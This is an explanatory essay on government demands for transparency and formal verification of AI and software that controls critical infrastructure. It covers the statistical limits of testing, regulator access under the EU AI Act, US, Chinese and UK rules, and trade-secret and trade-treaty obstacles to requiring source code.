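# Government demands for transparency and program verification in AI systems that control critical resources

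## What is proposed, and why testing alone is not enough

Software, some of it now AI, controls critical resources, meaning services whose failure endangers life or the economy and the equipment that delivers them. This software opens valves in waterworks, matches supply to demand on power grids, keeps trains apart, meters drugs into patients and settles payments. Under one proposal, regulators would require that it be open to inspection, and governments would fund research into program verification, which is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification.

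Transparency and verification are of little use without each other. Nobody can prove anything about a program without having the program, or at least an exact description of it. And an inspector who receives ten million lines of code learns little from them without the means to analyze them.

A specification states precisely what a program must and must not do. For a controller that fills a town's water tank, it might require the inlet valve to be shut whenever the level sensor reads above 4.5 meters. Tests check the controller on selected readings, while a proof covers every sequence of readings that the specification allows for. The proof still depends on a set of assumptions, called its trusted base: that the specification is right, that the hardware and surroundings behave as the engineers modeled them, and that the proof checker (a small program that accepts a proof only if every step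 follows) is sound. If the sensor sticks at 3 meters, for example, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid. Engineers therefore combine proof with tests, reviews and operating history to build assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is safe enough.

Transparency means access to information about a system, such as its code, trained model, documents, logs and incident records. A demand for transparency is vague unless it specifies who gets access. The operator, such as a water company, needs enough to run the controller, repair it and switch it off. A regulator needs enough to check the vendor's claims, and can do so without revealing the vendor's secrets. The public could use access to hold the operator and the regulator to account, but attackers can read anything that is made public. Someone can therefore consistently support giving the regulator access to nearly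 everything and the public access to very little.

### From advice to action

"Control" covers a wide range of uses. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, December 2025 guidance from nine cybersecurity agencies in seven countries, sorts uses of AI by their distance from the machinery. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, led the work. Farthest away, on a company's business networks, AI agents and language models help improve office processes and analyze plant data. At the level of a whole site, models predict when equipment will need maintenance and recommend actions to operators. Closer still, they watch a single process or production line for early signs of trouble and alert the people running it. At the level of the equipment, some modern programmable logic controllers,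 the rugged small computers that switch pumps and breakers, run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state.

Other accounts from 2026 also describe AI moving closer to direct control of equipment. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* reports that US infrastructure operators already use AI for real-time load management and, more recently, for decision support in which several AI agents work together. *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that early adopters in factories and electric grids are starting to move AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Dragos sells protection against the resulting risks, so it has some interest in the trend being real.

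Advice belongs on this scale because people come to rely on it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely on an AI may miss whatever the AI misses and may lose the skill of running the plant by hand. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

These accounts describe types of use, but it is much harder to find out which plant runs which model. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the observation that little is known about where and how operators use AI, or how dependent on it they have become. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, published by the trade association techUK in December 2026, calls on government to begin by mapping this use and dependence, and who is responsible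 for each system. This is a modest request, but without such a map regulators could make little use of a right to inspect software.

### Where the proposal comes from

The technical idea is older than the policy. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser described what he called a common view in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Testing a system as a black box, by feeding it inputs and watching the outputs, gives some confidence in it. If people can also understand its inner workings, they can check it in more ways, including by formal proof. But the most capable AI methods, including neural networks, tend to be the hardest to inspect, while rule systems and decision trees are easy to read and usually less powerful. Muehlhauser concluded that society could invest disproportionately in inspectable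 methods and in techniques for making opaque ones easier to inspect.

In that post, transparency is a property of a system's design, distinct from access to the system. Anyone can download the weights of an open neural network and still understand very little about how it works. Muehlhauser also doubted whether the view would hold for large systems. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but it is not obvious which is easier with 100,000 of each, or how much depends on the quality of the tools for inspecting them.

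One of the post's unconvinced readers objected that inspectability is only a means to safety, and stops helping once a system is complex enough. This reader thought engineers would do better to build in layers, each designed to be easy to check. The objection is weaker than it looks. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper by Johnson and Butler, makes nearly the same recommendation as a condition for proof, on the grounds that formal verification is tractable only when the designers have built the system to suit it.

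Another reader argued that seeing the source code is harmful, because reviewers absorb the programmer's assumptions from the names and comments and then leave out tests they would otherwise have written. This may well be true of human reviewers, but it doesn't apply to a proof tool, which ignores comments. A good reply at the time used the example of quicksort, a standard sorting routine, which looks fast when run on a thousand large random lists. Those tests would almost never include one of the rare lists on which its running time grows with the square of the length, but someone who has read the code can construct such a list and use it to bring the system down.

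*Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025) is the closest thing to an official version of the proposal. CISA wrote it with the Pentagon's advanced research agency DARPA, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the National Security Agency. It defines software understanding as building and assessing software so as to verify its function, safety and security in all conditions, including hostile ones. The gap is between the software manufacturers can produce and what they can understand. The agencies blame decades in which investment in writing software outpaced investment in analyzing it.

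Operators lack better tools, so they now rely on attestations (a developer's statement that it followed secure practices), monitoring, and software bills of materials, which list a product's components. CISA and its co-authors grant that all of these have some use but find them insufficient for critical infrastructure. They say little about why, but the reasons are easy to see. An attestation describes how the developer worked. A bill of materials covers only the components, which vendors often describe vaguely or leave out. Monitoring catches behavior only after it has happened. An operator cannot use any of them to determine, before switching a controller on, whether it can ever open two particular valves at once.

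The same agencies urge manufacturers to add attestation by a trusted third party, and urge customers to buy products that have it. This is a little odd, because although an outside reviewer removes the developer's conflict of interest, the reviewer has no better tools than the developer unless someone builds them.

Building them is most of what the agencies ask for:

- In procurement, they want the government to rethink how it buys, so that its purchases reward suppliers who adopt better methods of analysis as these appear.
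- In law, they want relief from legal and policy obstacles that keep operators from examining the software they depend on, above all software from suppliers. As the tools mature, policy should require an adequate account of a program's behavior before it enters a critical system.
- In research, they want reusable analysis tools, secure code libraries, common data standards and rigorous threat models, using formal methods (the family of mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying software), AI and whatever else works.
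- In funding, they point to the CHIPS and Science Act, with its $11 billion for hardware research and $39 billion in incentives for facilities and equipment, and call for similar levels of investment in software.

The agencies name no statute to amend and set no deadline. They want operators and the government to have access, and they do not propose making the information public. They present other governments' access as a danger. Russia has demanded to see software details in exchange for entry to its market, and China requires a security review of software that might affect its national security. The agencies say such policies are among the things that help rivals find and exploit weaknesses. An American regulator with the same access would learn of the same weaknesses and would have to keep them secret.

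The argument for spending on the scale of the chip program is in some tension with a statement by Kathleen Fisher, who then directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office. She said in *Closing the software understanding gap* (2025), DARPA's announcement of the report, that the tools to cut software vulnerabilities greatly already exist. The reason for spending that much seems to be that existing tools work on selected problems. CISA and its co-authors observe that large technology companies have found rigorous analysis worth paying for in such cases, but that market incentives do little to extend it beyond them.

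By 2026 the argument had become one about timing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the consequences ever since. It predicts that AI will repeat the pattern with higher stakes. As AI displaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails, and precautions that are affordable now will become prohibitively expensive once operators have built their plants around it. The paper's aim is resilience, which is broader than inspection or proof. Its timing argument supports acting early but doesn't show which precautions are worth the effort. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) proposes a faster schedule. Because AI is speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities,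 it recommends that experts from across the sectors meet in cycles of four to six weeks and produce guidance for operators on using AI to assess their own code.

### What a failure-free test shows

For many purposes, operators can test software for long enough to make these measures unnecessary. A short calculation shows the point at which testing is no longer enough.

Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). Suppose it does run for T hours without failing. A tester can reject any failure rate so high that this clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline rate is the one for which

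e^(−λT) = 0.05, so that λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

After T hours of testing without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below a target r therefore requires about 3/r hours of failure-free testing.

| Target: no more than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
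| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | about 4 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is the usual requirement for civil transport aircraft, one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, as *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. A waterworks might reasonably accept the failure rate in the first row, and testing would then be enough.

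Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from the tester's prior beliefs and updates them. If the tester begins in a particular kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, a program that has run for T hours without failure has a T/(T + t) chance of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving a thousand more. A tester with strong prior grounds for confidence can claim more than this, but the extra confidence comes from those grounds. In one of their examples, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and is willing to test for a thousand essentially has to believe in the million before testing starts.

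The paper also considers whether those grounds could come from the developer's track record. If a development method has succeeded all n times it has been used, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh system falls short.

In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a related sum at NASA. They took a stricter requirement, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each, and asked how long a tester should expect to wait to see a single failure. The answer for one copy is 1.14 million years. (They also arrive at a figure of 342 years, for 10,000 copies and three failures. The resemblance to the table is a coincidence.)

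These calculations rest on assumptions that mostly make testing look more reliable than it is. One is that the failure rate stays constant, but an AI model may become less accurate as the data it receives diverges from its training data, a problem that CISA and ASD's ACSC list as model drift. Another is that the test inputs resemble real use. In 2007, as CISA and its co-authors recount, twelve F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost navigation, fuel and communication systems when an onboard computer crashed at the International Date Line; evidently no earlier test had caught the fault. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption by looking for inputs that ordinary use would never produce.

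The program also has to stay the same. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T. If the developer then repairs the fault, the result is strictly speaking a new program, and the repair may have introduced a new fault. Testing and repair improve software, but with sharply diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total test time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures get fixed early, and the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

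### More copies and faster clocks

Running many copies at once divides the calendar time needed by the number of copies, as the table's last column shows, provided that the copies receive different and realistic inputs. A thousand copies fed the same data provide no more evidence than one. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of fault-tolerant systems would rarely allow more than ten test copies. Copies of pure software are far cheaper, and a product with many customers accumulates hours quickly, but those hours come after deployment, so the testing is done on customers.

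Simulation is the more serious answer. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time, on 1,000 machines, gets through 3 billion hours in about four months. Revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast, cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible. That still leaves doubts about whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that judges the results can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The realism of the simulated world is also in doubt. If there is one chance in a hundred that the simulator leaves out the condition that causes the failures, no number of runs inside it will make that chance any smaller.

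The benefit of fast testing also depends on how often the system has to make a decision. For a program that takes one input a day and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 1.32 years against their stricter requirement. At ten inputs a second, which is typical of flight control, testing at that speed is no faster than normal operation, and the expected time is again 1.14 million years. Testing might therefore be practical for a program that plans reservoir releases once a day but not for one that steadies a grid from moment to moment. Butler and Finelli add that systems that make decisions less often usually need more computing time for each one, which reduces the gain.

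Engineers have also tried having separate teams write versions of the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. If three versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, and failed independently, two of them would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions and a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

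One option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers also had to provide separate safety mechanisms. By the same arithmetic as before, about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure support that figure, which is a feasible test.

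Where no backup is possible, the confidence that testing cannot provide has to come from knowledge of how the program works. This is the main argument for proof and for the access it requires, but it is weaker than its advocates sometimes suppose. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the world. Butler and Finelli argue that if no feasible test can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, no experiment can show that verified programs achieve it either. Anyone who chooses proof at that level over having several versions of a program vote is relying on extrapolation or argument.

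## What the law lets governments see

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the EU, gives public authorities a legal right to inspect some of the AI that runs critical resources. A single case shows how far that right reaches. Suppose a vendor sells a water company an AI model that watches the pressure in a town's mains and closes a valve when it predicts that a pipe will burst. (In the Act's vocabulary the vendor is the "provider" and the water company the "deployer".)

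The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package of simplifications called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is the legal text, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes article by article. The amendments left the content of most of the vendor's duties unchanged, but postponed them and changed which systems they apply to.

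### Which systems the Act covers

What governments can see under the Act depends almost entirely on whether a system counts as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its point 2 covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if the vendor intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only purposes such as efficiency, convenience or better performance, but Article 6(1b) brings back any whose failure would endanger health and safety.

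The pressure model matches an example of a high-risk system in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026), an AI pressure sensor in a water network. But the Commission counts such a component as high-risk only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the network and the company using it has been designated a critical entity by a member state under a separate directive on resilience. The same model in a waterworks without that designation falls outside the rules.

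The designation can be confidential, so a vendor may not know whether its customer has one. The Commission says a designated company can require compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchase contract without giving the reason, but this depends on the company remembering to include the requirement.

The line is harder to follow for electricity. The Commission classifies an AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown. It excludes an AI that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, because this only "enriches" the operator's decision, although a person in the control room decides in both cases. It also excludes systems that forecast demand, warn of outages, or forecast grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals. The Commission concedes that errors in the imbalance forecasts could affect grid stability and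 lead to a malfunction in supply, but sees no direct link between the system and any harm.

The draft's position is defensible for most forecasts, since grid operators hold reserves in case a forecast is wrong. It is less convincing where staff have come to rely on the AI's advice, and it is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b), which the legislators adopted two months after the draft. A blackout endangers patients in hospitals and people on ventilators at home. If a bad forecast could cause one, the system seems to qualify even if it doesn't directly control any equipment.

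The Commission also tells assessors to consider whether there is a backup that could prevent the harm on its own. An independent relief valve makes the town's pipes safer, but it may also mean that the regulator doesn't get to see the AI model.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version was planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026), which expected even the draft to shape how national authorities read the law.

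A vendor can also claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The vendor must then document its assessment, register the system and hand over the documentation if an authority requests it. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, predicts that this exemption will be of little use in infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than a narrow task. A vendor can avoid these duties more easily by deciding that its product is not a safety component, which leaves it with no assessment to document and nothing to register. An authority that disagreed would first have to find out that the product existed, which is hard while nobody has mapped where operators use AI.

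### What the vendor writes down, and who reads it

Before selling the pressure model, the vendor must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's design, training data and test results. The vendor must keep this file up to date and available for ten years, and give it to a national authority that makes a reasoned request.

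The model must also record events automatically throughout its life. The vendor keeps any logs under its control for at least six months, and an authority can request them. In a waterworks, the logs are more likely to be stored on the water company's computers. According to a checklist in an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' writing, operators must keep the logs they control, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it dangerous.

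The water company receives instructions for use, which must state how accurate the model was in testing, what could make it less accurate, which risks the vendor foresees, how to interpret the output, and what maintenance and updates the model needs. The design must let staff override the model or stop it in a safe state. Under these provisions, the company has no right to the code, the training data or the full technical file. It might learn that the model missed two bursts in a hundred during testing but not be able to find out why.

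Nobody outside the vendor has to examine any of this before the model starts operating a town's water valves. Under Article 43(2), the vendor of an infrastructure system assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. The omnibus did not change this, and one of its recitals says that the only Annex III uses that currently involve outside assessors are biometric ones, such as face recognition.

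The vendor must also register the model, but Article 49(5) sends infrastructure systems to national registers instead of the EU's public database of high-risk systems. The Mondaq checklist omits this exception. Keeping such a list from attackers is reasonable, but a vendor that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must register in the EU database, and that requirement has no exception for infrastructure. As written, the rules appear to let the public look up a water utility's AI system if the vendor considers it harmless, but not if the vendor admits it is high-risk.

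### When an authority can read the code

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale. Article 74(12) gives them full access to the vendor's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. This access can be remote where suitable.

Under Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority can obtain source code only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request and need the code to judge whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted testing and auditing based on the vendor's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Confidentiality rules cover whatever the authority obtains, which is one way the Act protects trade secrets.

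An authority can meet those conditions more easily when the vendor claims higher reliability for its software. If the vendor promises no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, an authority could check the figure by running 30 copies on realistic data for about six weeks, and would struggle to justify a demand for the code. Checking a promise of one failure in a million hours would take the same 30 copies more than 11 years, so an authority could argue, before any testing starts, that testing is insufficient.

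A neural network's source code may be less useful to an authority than its weights, the numbers that training produced. The code that runs a trained network can be short and generic, while the network's behavior depends on the weights. Article 74(13) does not mention weights. Annex VII gives access to trained models and their parameters, but only to outside assessors, who play no part in infrastructure cases. An authority might get more access under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product inspection, which remains available alongside the AI Act. It lets authorities inspect premises without notice, buy samples and reverse-engineer them, and demand access to embedded software where they need it to judge compliance. Weights stored inside a valve controller are plausibly embedded software, but the courts have not settled this.

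These powers belong to national authorities. The omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not infrastructure systems. For the systems it oversees, the Office can order explanations and impose daily penalties. If the pressure model ran on a large language model and the national authority could not get information about the language model, the authority could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

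Vendors must also report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within ten if someone has died. The limit is two days for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. It isn't clear what counts as irreversible, since power is eventually restored after nearly every blackout. A long blackout would often have to be reported anyway, because serious harm to health, property or the environment also counts as a serious incident. The vendor may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause until it has informed the authorities. Vendors that already report under equivalent EU laws are largely exempt from the reporting duty. The article on incidents gives the public no right to read the reports.

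A vendor that breaks its main duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for misleading an authority is €7.5 million or 1%, again whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum in each case is the lower of the two figures.

### The delay to December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed in May to delay them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems under Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 where the AI is a safety component of a product that has its own EU safety law, such as pressure equipment.

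The treatment of older systems may matter more than the 16 months. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system on the market before the deadline stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. A recital extends this to every later unit of the same type and model. A vendor could sell one pressure controller in November 2027 and keep selling identical ones for years without any duty to document, log or self-assess. Waterworks and substations keep equipment for decades, so much of what they run could remain exempt for its working life. The rule also gives vendors a reason not to improve their designs. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. This may cover many municipal waterworks, depending on whether they count as public authorities.

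### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the state law that sounds most like one requires much less than its name implies. The Mondaq article lists Montana's 2025 law as *Creating the Right to Compute Act and Requiring Shutdowns of AI Controlled Critical Infrastructure*. The bill as introduced would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control, but that requirement seems to have been removed before enactment. The enacted section requires the operator to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking a recognized framework into account. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal rules is enough. The section does not require the operator to send the policy to a regulator, and it sets no penalty. Most of the law restrains government by requiring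 that any limit on the private use of computing be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

One framework the Montana law names comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but cannot enforce this one. In April 2026 NIST announced work on a version for critical infrastructure. The planned contents, according to a law firm's briefing for energy companies on Mondaq (2026), include deterministic behavior (the same input always produces the same output), the ability to fail safely and lose functions gradually, resistance to manipulation, and rigorous testing of AI used alongside old control systems. NIST also plans guidance on AI agents that act with little supervision and on bills of materials for AI systems.

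The profile will be voluntary, but the briefing predicts that it will become the practical baseline for American energy companies. It notes that federal pipeline directives already let operators use NIST's cybersecurity framework to demonstrate compliance, insurers write NIST guidance into their terms, and plaintiffs cite it as evidence of reasonable care. Law firms have an interest in making voluntary guidance sound urgent, but guidance does gain force in these ways. This mostly happens after an accident or when a contract is renewed, and it doesn't entitle a regulator to see anything beforehand.

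In 2022 the White House budget office began requiring federal agencies to obtain attestations from their software suppliers. In January 2026 it withdrew that requirement and let each agency decide, based on its own assessment of the risk, whether to ask for an attestation or a software bill of materials. These documents go only to federal buyers, so a private water company would have to negotiate the same terms for itself.

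Under a 2022 statute, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the software components in any medical device that can connect to the internet before selling the device. The list must include commercial and open-source components, but the statute doesn't require the company to provide the source code.

A June 2026 executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, the legal publication Lawfare reported in October. The framework concerns only the models themselves, so officials would not learn from it that a utility had connected one to its pumps.

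### China and the United Kingdom

China can review software when an operator of critical information infrastructure buys it. Under the Cybersecurity Review Measures, whose current version took effect in 2022, the operator must judge whether a purchase could affect national security. If it could, the operator must apply for a review and submit the procurement documents, an analysis of the risk, and anything else the review office requires. The office considers whether someone could use the product to seize control of the infrastructure or disrupt it, whether supplies might stop for political reasons, and how open and transparent the product is. An operator that uses a product without the required review faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price.

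These reviews give the state wide access and the public almost none. In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from the American chipmaker Micron had failed a review, and told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator cited serious security problems but did not describe them, so outsiders can't tell how much technical analysis lay behind the decision or whether politics played a part. The system clearly works as a way to exclude a supplier, but there is much less evidence that it finds faults.

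Britain relies on existing sector regulators. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the regulators responsible for energy, water, transport and health care can demand information from operators of essential services, inspect them, and fine them up to £17 million for serious breaches. These rules cover the security of network and information systems, so they apply to AI only when it is part of such a system. Regulators also send their demands for information mainly to operators, who cannot hand over code that their vendors never gave them.

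A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will revise this regime. techUK welcomes the bill but argues that sector regulators, rather than the bill, should continue to govern AI. It wants the regulators to publish shared expectations, set criteria for when an AI-assisted decision needs extra safeguards, and add AI to existing incident-reporting schemes. Beyond that, it favours relying on voluntary assurance and procurement. Most infrastructure operators buy their AI, so they can insist on evidence at the time of purchase, and a vendor could reuse the same evidence for many customers.

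That is a sensible observation about who has leverage, but techUK represents technology companies, and under a voluntary scheme the vendor decides what to disclose. A large electricity network can refuse to buy without good evidence, but a small water company with only one suitable supplier probably can't.

### Tests rather than proof

None of these rules requires a proof that the software is correct, though a few older industry-specific mandates do. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires vendors to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is a statistical standard. The Act also requires procedures for "design verification", and NIST plans guidance on "verification", but both use the word to mean checking a system against its requirements by any suitable method.

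The AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness are largely goal-based. They specify the result and leave the method to the developer, so most of them are compatible with proof. The vendor of the pressure model could include a proof in its technical file, and an authority would have to consider it. If the EU ever came to expect proof for some components, it would probably do so through the technical standards still in preparation, because a vendor that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply.

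| Rule | Who sees what | When | Binding? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure safety components | Authority: documents, data and logs, with source code as a last resort. Operator: instructions. Public: no entry in the EU database | On request, from 2 December 2027; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Montana's 2025 law | Operator: its own risk policy, with no duty to file it | After deployment | Yes | None stated |
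| NIST infrastructure profile | Operator: test evidence and component lists, if the vendor agrees | In preparation | No | None directly |
| US federal software purchasing | Buying agency: signed attestation or component list | At purchase, if the agency asks | Only through the contract | Loss of the sale; prosecution for deliberate falsehood |
| US law on connected medical devices | FDA: component list | Before sale | Yes | FDA can refuse the device |
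| China's cybersecurity reviews | Review office: contract, risk analysis and whatever else it requires | Before use | Yes | One to ten times the purchase price |
| UK sector regulation | Regulator: information about the operator's systems and their security | On demand | Yes for security; AI assurance is voluntary | Up to £17 million |

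## Obstacles to demanding disclosure

The EU demands source code only as a last resort because companies and their lawyers seriously object to handing it over. Disclosure can expose trade secrets and help attackers, trade treaties restrict what governments may demand, and regulators may be unable to understand what they receive. American financial regulators faced nearly all of these problems at once.

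### Trade secrets and Regulation AT

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American futures and derivatives markets. Its *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually called Regulation AT, proposed risk controls for trading by computer. It also proposed that each covered firm keep a repository of its trading code, with a record of who had changed the code, when and why. Firms would have held the repositories themselves, but the CFTC's general rule on business records would have applied to them. According to the National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*, firms must open records covered by that rule to any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department and produce them promptly. Officials could therefore have requested a firm's trading code, including the strategy it contained, as easily as any other business record.

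Disclosure can ruin a trading program, because a rival who learns that it buys whenever a price crosses a certain level can buy a moment earlier. Firms told the CFTC that hackers might steal the code from government servers, and some argued that its proposed rule was unconstitutional. One commenter asked whether Microsoft would have to disclose Excel's code because a trader had built an algorithm in a spreadsheet. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the code provisions the most important part of the proposal. It said that without the code, investigators would have to reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone, which it considered impossible.

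The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) revised the plan. Staff would be able to get code only by subpoena, typically in an enforcement case, or by a "special call" for market oversight, such as studying a sudden disruption. The commissioners would have to approve either. Firms would keep their code, change records and activity logs for five years. The CFTC added the logs because several commenters had said that code alone would not explain why a program had traded as it did.

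Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, replied that the agency could already subpoena code, so the only question was whether the owner had any say. The recipient of a subpoena can contest its scope, timing and manner, but the special call offered no such chance. It would be no faster either, since both needed a vote. Giancarlo also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from one federal agency, and a retiring employee of a banking regulator had left with thousands of files on two thumb drives that the regulator never got back. The CFTC's own servers had crashed in an attack hours after firms learned that the revised plan was going ahead. (That was a denial-of-service attack, which blocks a server without stealing anything from it.)

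The proposal stalled after Giancarlo became the agency's chairman in 2017. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) withdrew it on a three-to-two vote and ruled out requiring firms to hand over code without a subpoena. Heath Tarbert, by then the chairman, objected to prescriptive rules, which name the methods a firm must use. Regulation AT would have held firms to a list of controls drawn up in 2015, and futures volumes had grown by more than half since then.

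The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) instead sets out three general principles that apply to exchanges, not trading firms. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must also apply risk controls to all electronic orders and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions.

The CFTC kept the power to subpoena code, so it lost less access than one might think from the dispute. Losing the duty to preserve code may be more regrettable, because a subpoena cannot recover a version that the firm has already overwritten. Even the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, accepted a flexible form of that duty, but it was dropped with the rest of the proposal.

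The trade-secret objection is weaker for water and power than for trading. A rival who reads a valve controller's code can copy it, but cannot profit by acting before the owner does. Confidentiality law already covers copying, and federal officials who leak trade secrets can go to prison. A regulator could address most of Giancarlo's objection by letting the owner contest a demand before a judge, provided the owner must preserve the code until the judge rules.

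### Trade treaties

Giancarlo also warned that demanding code at home would discredit American objections to similar demands by China. The United States has written restrictions on such demands into its trade agreements, which bind its partners' regulators and sometimes its own.

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) covers Japan, Canada, Australia, Britain and several other countries. Article 14.17, which appears in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, bars a member from requiring access to the source code of another member's software as a condition of import, sale or use. But the ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure, so Japan could require every foreign vendor of valve controllers for waterworks to hand over its code.

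The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) is stricter. Article 19.16 (International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023) protects algorithms as well as source code and has no exemption for critical infrastructure. But it lets a regulator or court require the owner to preserve code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks.

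Suppose an American company sells a pressure controller in Canada. If the controller floods a street, a Canadian regulator can demand the code. Under the ban, the regulator probably can't require every vendor to deposit its code before making a sale. It is unclear whether examining one product before approving it would count as a "specific" examination. The ban also doesn't specify a recipient, so a rule making vendors open their code to an independent laboratory might breach it too.

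Governments can still demand some disclosure. The chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so a city waterworks can ask for code in its tender, and a separate article of the agreement protects measures for essential security. A regulator can also demand test results, which are not source code. Neural-network weights may fall outside the ban as well, because it covers only source code and algorithms "expressed in that source code", and weights are numbers stored separately.

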